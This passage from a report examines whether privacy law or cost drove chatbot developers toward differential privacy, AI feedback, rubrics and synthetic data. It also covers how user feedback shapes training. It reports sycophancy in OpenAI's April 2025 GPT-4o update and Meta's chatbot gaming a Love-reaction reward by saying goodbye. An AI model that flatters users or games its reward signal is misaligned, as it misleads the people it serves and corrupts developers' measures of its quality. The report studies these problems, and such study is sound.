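A developer that adds noise only during training still collects and stores the original conversations, so its duties on notice, legal basis, sensitive data, storage, access and erasure remain. The noise also doesn't protect users' privacy from contractors who read the original conversations.

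Adding noise on the rater's device changes more, because the developer never receives the true choice and cannot leak it. But a noisy choice linked to a worker number still relates to that rater, so the developer must still give notice and have a legal basis. Noise also makes it harder to check the rater's work. At $\varepsilon=1$, a careful rater who answers 90% of test questions correctly would appear to get about 68% right, while someone clicking at random would still get 50%.

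Differential privacy has its clearest legal benefits in the balancing test and in erasure requests. In the balancing test, a regulator could count it as a safeguard. If a user asks for erasure, the developer still has to delete the stored conversation. But with a small privacy budget for everything that user contributed, the trained model would be nearly the same as if the user had never taken part, so there would be little reason to retrain it.

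Despite these benefits, large developers apparently have not adopted differential privacy for preference training, since none appears to have reported using it. Researchers at Alibaba helped develop PrivDPO, but this does not show that the company trains its own chatbots that way. Apple avoids part of the problem by not training its foundation models on users' private data or interactions (Apple, 2025). For a developer that does train on conversations, differential privacy adds costs and may make the chatbot worse, while most of the developer's legal duties stay the same. Developers could have more reason to use it if the methods improve, because a regulator applying the necessity test could then ask why they had not.

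## AI feedback and synthetic data: is privacy law the reason?

A developer can also reduce its need for personal data by having a model pick the better answer in place of a human rater (AI feedback), or write prompts or conversations that would otherwise come from users (synthetic data). Both methods spread while regulators were acting against chatbot developers. The evidence suggests that privacy law has influenced whose conversations companies train on, but that cost and speed better explain the rise of AI feedback.

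### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's researchers published the best-known early method in December 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how they trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people which answers were harmful. Instead, they wrote a short list of principles, which they call a constitution. The method has five steps:

1. A chatbot already trained to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi.
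2. The researchers ask it to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and then to rewrite the answer. They do this four times for each prompt.
3. They train a language model to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. This model writes two new answers to each prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with a randomly chosen principle, and picks the better one.
5. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then use its scores to train the chatbot, much as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

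A rater's click records only which answer the rater preferred. The feedback model gives a probability for each answer, so the reward model can also learn that some comparisons are close. When Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason in writing before choosing, it became overconfident. They got better results by limiting its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

People still supplied much of the data. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, while a model wrote the other 140,335.

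Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained entirely on human feedback, and not much less helpful. It explained its objections to harmful requests, whereas the older chatbot often gave evasive replies. The comparison was not quite even, because crowdworkers had tended to reward evasive answers when Anthropic collected the older human labels, but for the new tests the researchers told them to prefer answers that engaged with the request. With too much training on AI feedback, the chatbot also became harsh, or told people who sent harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

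Bai and colleagues give four reasons for developing constitutional AI, and privacy is not one of them. They wanted to use AI to help supervise other AI, make the chatbot less evasive, state the training goals in a form people could read, and change those goals without collecting new human labels.

### Comparing AI and human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) tested more directly whether AI labels could replace human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compares reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with the same training on AI feedback (RLAIF). The researchers gave a language model instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and asked it to explain which was better. They then added its explanation to the prompt and measured how likely the model was to choose each answer.

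The order of the answers affected the result. When the researchers swapped them, the largest model still picked the same position in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%. They therefore asked twice, once in each order, and averaged the two probabilities. If the model gave answer $a$ a 90% chance when it came first and 50% when it came second, the label $q$ would be 0.7. The reward model then minimises

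$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,a)-r(x,b)$$

This is the ordinary loss when $q$ is 1. When $q$ is 0.7, the loss is smallest if the reward model also gives $a$ a 70% chance of winning, which requires a reward gap of about 0.85.

The table compares the two methods. People judged the answers in the first three rows, and the last three show how often each reward model agreed with people's choices.

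| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those from before preference training | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to those from before preference training | 63% | 64% |
| Answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model accuracy, summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Reward model accuracy, helpfulness | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Reward model accuracy, harmlessness | 69.7% | 72.1% |

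The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, so AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for summaries and helpfulness. It worked better for harmlessness. But the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting people's choices. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well it trains a chatbot.

They estimate that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67 at 2023 prices, excluding expenses such as rater training. A million labels would have cost $60,000 instead of $670,000. A large developer could afford either, so the saving matters most to a developer that needs new labels every time its model changes.

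Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the reward model with a language model that scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training. This worked at least as well and required no stored comparisons. However, the prompts still came from people's Reddit posts and from conversations that crowdworkers had held with a chatbot. AI feedback replaces the rater's choice, but a developer that wants to avoid using people's words also needs synthetic prompts.

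### How developers combine feedback now

Both experiments used models far weaker than today's, and developers have since combined AI feedback with other signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three sources of reward in current use: human preferences, automatic checks and rubrics. Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, because software can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the developer combines the results into one score. For the French user's question about lending money to Marc, the criteria might be that the answer considers her income and suggests a written agreement.

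*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including those from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as evidence that large-scale training uses rubrics, judgments written by models and programmatic checks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback began as a substitute for human preference labels and later expanded to rubrics. OpenAI also uses a mixture of reward signals, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the questions behind them, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

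Human judgments can also shape training indirectly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) presents a model that writes rubrics for judging research reports. In training, the model earns a reward if its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. It also earns rewards for correct formatting and for quality as judged by another model, but these don't come directly from human comparisons. The rubrics can then be used to score many reports that no rater has read.

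These methods differ in how much personal data they need. A mathematics problem with a known solution usually needs none. A rubric reduces the need for raters, but a developer that applies it to a real conversation still processes the user's data.

### Four tests of the legal explanation

Timing is the first reason to doubt that privacy enforcement was the main reason for AI feedback. Bai and colleagues published their method more than three months before Italy's emergency order against ChatGPT, and about a year and a half before Meta paused its European training plan. The GDPR had applied since 2018, so Anthropic could have been preparing for enforcement, but OpenAI developed InstructGPT with human feedback while the same law was in force. Several companies also expanded their use of conversations after regulators intervened, when they should have been reducing it if enforcement were the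 main reason for AI feedback. Microsoft announced in August 2024 that it would train on conversations, Meta followed in April 2025, and Anthropic made training on them the default in August 2025.

Developers' stated reasons also point to other causes. Lee and colleagues emphasise the cost of human labels, and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that they can be scarce or inconsistent. Researchers may not know about their company's legal concerns, or may not want to publish them, so their silence is weak evidence that privacy law played no part. But companies do mention privacy when it suits them. Apple presents its synthetic emails as a way to avoid collecting real ones, and Microsoft cites privacy laws to explain why it does not train on conversations from some countries.

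Microsoft's regional exclusions are the strongest evidence that the law has an effect. In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would train on consumers' conversations with its chatbot Copilot, but not on data from the European Economic Area "until further notice". It said it was introducing the change gradually to get it right and to comply with privacy laws. Office Watch's *Is Microsoft using your data to train Copilot AI* also listed Brazil, Canada, China and Israel as excluded. By December 2025, Microsoft's privacy FAQ listed exclusions for users in Brazil, China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam, but no longer for those in Canada or any EU country.

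The wording of the law cannot fully explain this list. The relevant parts of the GDPR had not changed when the EU countries disappeared from the list, and Turkey was not on it. Microsoft cites South Korean law only in general terms, and OpenAI and Google train on some South Korean users' conversations under the same law. Microsoft was probably acting on its own view of the legal risk. The EDPB had accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest could support AI development, which may have made Europe seem safer, but Microsoft has not given this as its reason.

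A company that excludes a country's users also does not have to replace their conversations with synthetic ones. Microsoft can train on Americans' conversations instead, and neither its announcement nor its FAQ mentions synthetic replacements. Microsoft wanted real conversations partly to learn colloquial phrases and local references, so excluding South Koreans protects their privacy, but Copilot may learn less about how they speak.

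Economic research, the fourth test, suggests that privacy law can make companies use less data. Mert Demirer and three other economists reported in 2024 that EU companies responded to the GDPR by cutting data storage by 26% and data processing by 15%, relative to comparable American companies. The economists studied customers of a large cloud provider, not AI developers, and storing less data is different from replacing it with synthetic data.

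Researchers could ask developers why they use AI feedback and synthetic data, but a company that uses them to save money may also cite privacy. A better test would compare how the use of AI feedback changed after a new privacy law among developers the law affected and those it did not. This would be difficult because large developers often train one model for many countries and seldom publish how much of each kind of feedback they use.

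### Cost, speed, consistency and harmful material

The kind of data that AI feedback replaces is another reason to doubt the legal explanation. A developer worried about privacy law would first try to replace users' conversations, which may mention illnesses, debts and details about other people. AI feedback mainly replaces raters' choices, which are among the easiest records to justify legally.

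Cost and speed explain this choice better. A developer that wants its chatbot to be less preachy can rewrite a principle and generate new labels, whereas human raters would need new instructions and time to relabel. The 2025 textbook also gives faster experimentation as a reason for using AI feedback.

The case for consistency is more mixed. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on summaries, the largest model agreed with human choices 78% of the time, while people in an earlier study agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. But the model also favoured whichever answer came first, and a developer could repeat that mistake across millions of labels. People have biases too, but their mistakes may partly cancel out.

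AI feedback has the benefit of exposing fewer people to harmful material. Bai and colleagues mention that developers may no longer need an "army" of people to trick chatbots into producing harmful content, work they call unsavoury. But people had still written almost a quarter of the harmful prompts in their experiment. This benefit also applies mostly to safety training, so it cannot explain why developers use AI feedback to improve summaries.

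Privacy law may still encourage AI feedback by making human data more expensive. A developer that sends conversations to raters has to filter them, sign contracts, arrange transfers abroad and respond to requests for access or erasure. AI labels on synthetic prompts avoid most of this work. But Lee and colleagues estimated that human labels cost about 11 times as much as AI labels even without counting these expenses, so AI feedback would have been attractive without any privacy law.

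### What regulators advise on synthetic data

The clearest legal push towards synthetic data comes from the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping, adopted in July 2026. The draft suggests that companies consider synthetic data before collecting real data and, where feasible, replace some or all of the real data with it afterwards. According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), the draft also presents synthetic data as a less intrusive alternative under the necessity test. Public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

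This advice came more than three years after Constitutional AI, so it cannot explain why developers first adopted AI feedback. It could still affect what they do next, because a company that never considered synthetic data would struggle to show that it needed real data.

The guidelines cover personal data that a company scrapes from outside sources. They expressly exclude an organisation's own data, which would normally include a developer's stored user conversations, but the EDPB notes that data protection law still applies to such data. The principles behind the advice, data minimisation and necessity, therefore apply to a developer's own records as much as to scraped websites.

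A chatbot developer can inform its users and ask for their consent, while a company that scrapes millions of websites usually has no contact with the people whose data it collects. The developer can protect users in ways that a scraper cannot, but this also makes poor notice or a missing choice harder to excuse. Conversations are also often more private than public web pages, which strengthens the case for trying synthetic prompts first.

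A developer could follow the advice by training one reward model on synthetic prompts and another on a small set of real ones, then testing both on conversations that users have agreed to share. If the synthetic prompts worked just as well for programming questions but not for relationship advice, the developer would have a reason to use real conversations only for relationship advice. People also disclose the most about themselves and others in those conversations, so the developer would still need strong safeguards and a valid legal basis.

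Synthetic data may also fill gaps that have little to do with law. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes experiments with WildChat, a public dataset of conversations that users shared in return for free access to a chatbot. The researchers kept the users' messages and replaced the chatbot's answers to avoid training on another company's model, whereas protecting privacy would require replacing the users' messages. For mathematics, they simulated users who pointed out errors, because no open dataset of such conversations existed.

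### Why developers still learn from users

If developers were abandoning human data, user feedback would be easy to drop first, because most of it is vague. *WildReward* (2026) uses a language model to classify users' follow-up messages in 10,000 WildChat exchanges. About 82% of these messages gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative, and about 1% were positive. Some users also complained when the chatbot had rightly refused a request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also describes such feedback as a noisy training signal.

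Meta nevertheless found a way to use it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would give an answer a heart, called a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers built a dataset of a million examples, each with up to ten conversation turns before the reaction. They combined this reward model with two others, for helpfulness and safety, trained on paid raters' judgments.

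The researchers tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means roughly 128 Love reactions per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to almost 19%. Users often give a Love reaction at the end of a friendly conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When Love reactions had the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every reply, even when the user had not finished. The loss of helpfulness showed up in the scores from the raters' reward model but not in the Love reactions.

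Love reactions increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues' method therefore learns a lot from conversations in which people may reveal intimate details, so replacing those conversations would protect privacy the most. But an AI judge would also find it hard to predict how users react to emotional support.

Cursor, a coding tool, trains on users' behaviour much more frequently. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company collects reactions to its Composer model, adjusts the model, tests it and can release a new version after about five hours. In a test on users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues prefer real users because simulated ones add errors, and they find a person much harder to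 simulate than a computer.

User feedback can also make a chatbot worse. It probably did so with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. The update combined a new reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, with newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

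Before releasing the update, OpenAI had tested it with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But these tests also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so they could share the new reward signal's bias towards agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI later admitted that it should have paid closer attention to them. It still described clicks as often useful and did not conclude that it should stop using them.

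The episode gives developers a reason unrelated to privacy to rely less on user feedback. It also weakens a developer's claim that it needs every click and the surrounding conversation, since more of the same feedback would not have corrected the bias. OpenAI needed a different kind of evidence, such as the contractors' judgments it later collected through Project Lily.

### What AI feedback cannot replace

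Developers that switch to AI feedback need fewer new human judgments, but they still depend on people's judgments, including old ones. Bai and colleagues started with a chatbot trained on human choices about helpfulness. Lee and colleagues used a judge model that had been trained on human writing and examples of how to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. They also used existing human choices to find the best instructions for the judge, and asked people to evaluate the final results.

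An AI judge also has to read the conversation it judges. If the developer used one for the French user's question, no contractor would learn about her illness. If the judge ran on the developer's servers in Europe, the developer could avoid sending the data abroad. But the developer would still be processing her health data, so Article 9 would apply. A written explanation of the judge's choice might repeat her diagnosis or Marc's debt, and the developer would then have another record to protect and delete.

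Synthetic conversations can contain personal data too. Barbero, Gu and colleagues found that some models wrote prompts closely matching those in their training data. A model trained on the user's conversation could therefore produce a "synthetic" story about a friend named Marc who owes €9,000. The developer could search for such copies by comparing synthetic conversations with the originals, but would then have to keep the originals longer. Generating conversations with a model that had never trained on private chats would be safer, though the conversations might be less realistic. PPC Land reports that the EDPB's draft counts measures against memorisation as a safeguard, so calling data synthetic should not end the assessment.

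The other problem is that an AI judge's preferences may differ from people's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the AI judge's preferences as a stand-in for people's and examines how the difference affects training. Suppose 60% of people prefer the more cautious of two styles of answer, but an AI judge chooses that style 70% of the time. A million AI labels would give a very precise estimate of 70%, but that would be ten percentage points too high. A random sample of 100 people would typically give an estimate within about five points of the right figure.

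A developer can combine the two by having both people and the AI judge label a small sample, then using the difference to correct the AI judge's other labels:

$$\hat q=\bar a_{\text{all}}+\big(\bar h_{\text{sample}}-\bar a_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

Here $\bar a$ is the share of cautious answers chosen by the AI judge, and $\bar h$ the share chosen by people. The correction removes the bias on average, but it does not always save many human labels. To get the precision that 100 human labels would give without AI, the developer needs about 88 if the judge agrees with people in 78% of cases, and about 38 if it agrees in 90%.

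This correction works only for the population that the sample represents. The PRISM study found that people from different groups preferred different chatbots, so an AI judge corrected to match the average person could still misjudge what a minority wants. To check for this, the developer has to ask people from that minority, and may need to record the sensitive characteristics it hoped to avoid collecting by using AI feedback.
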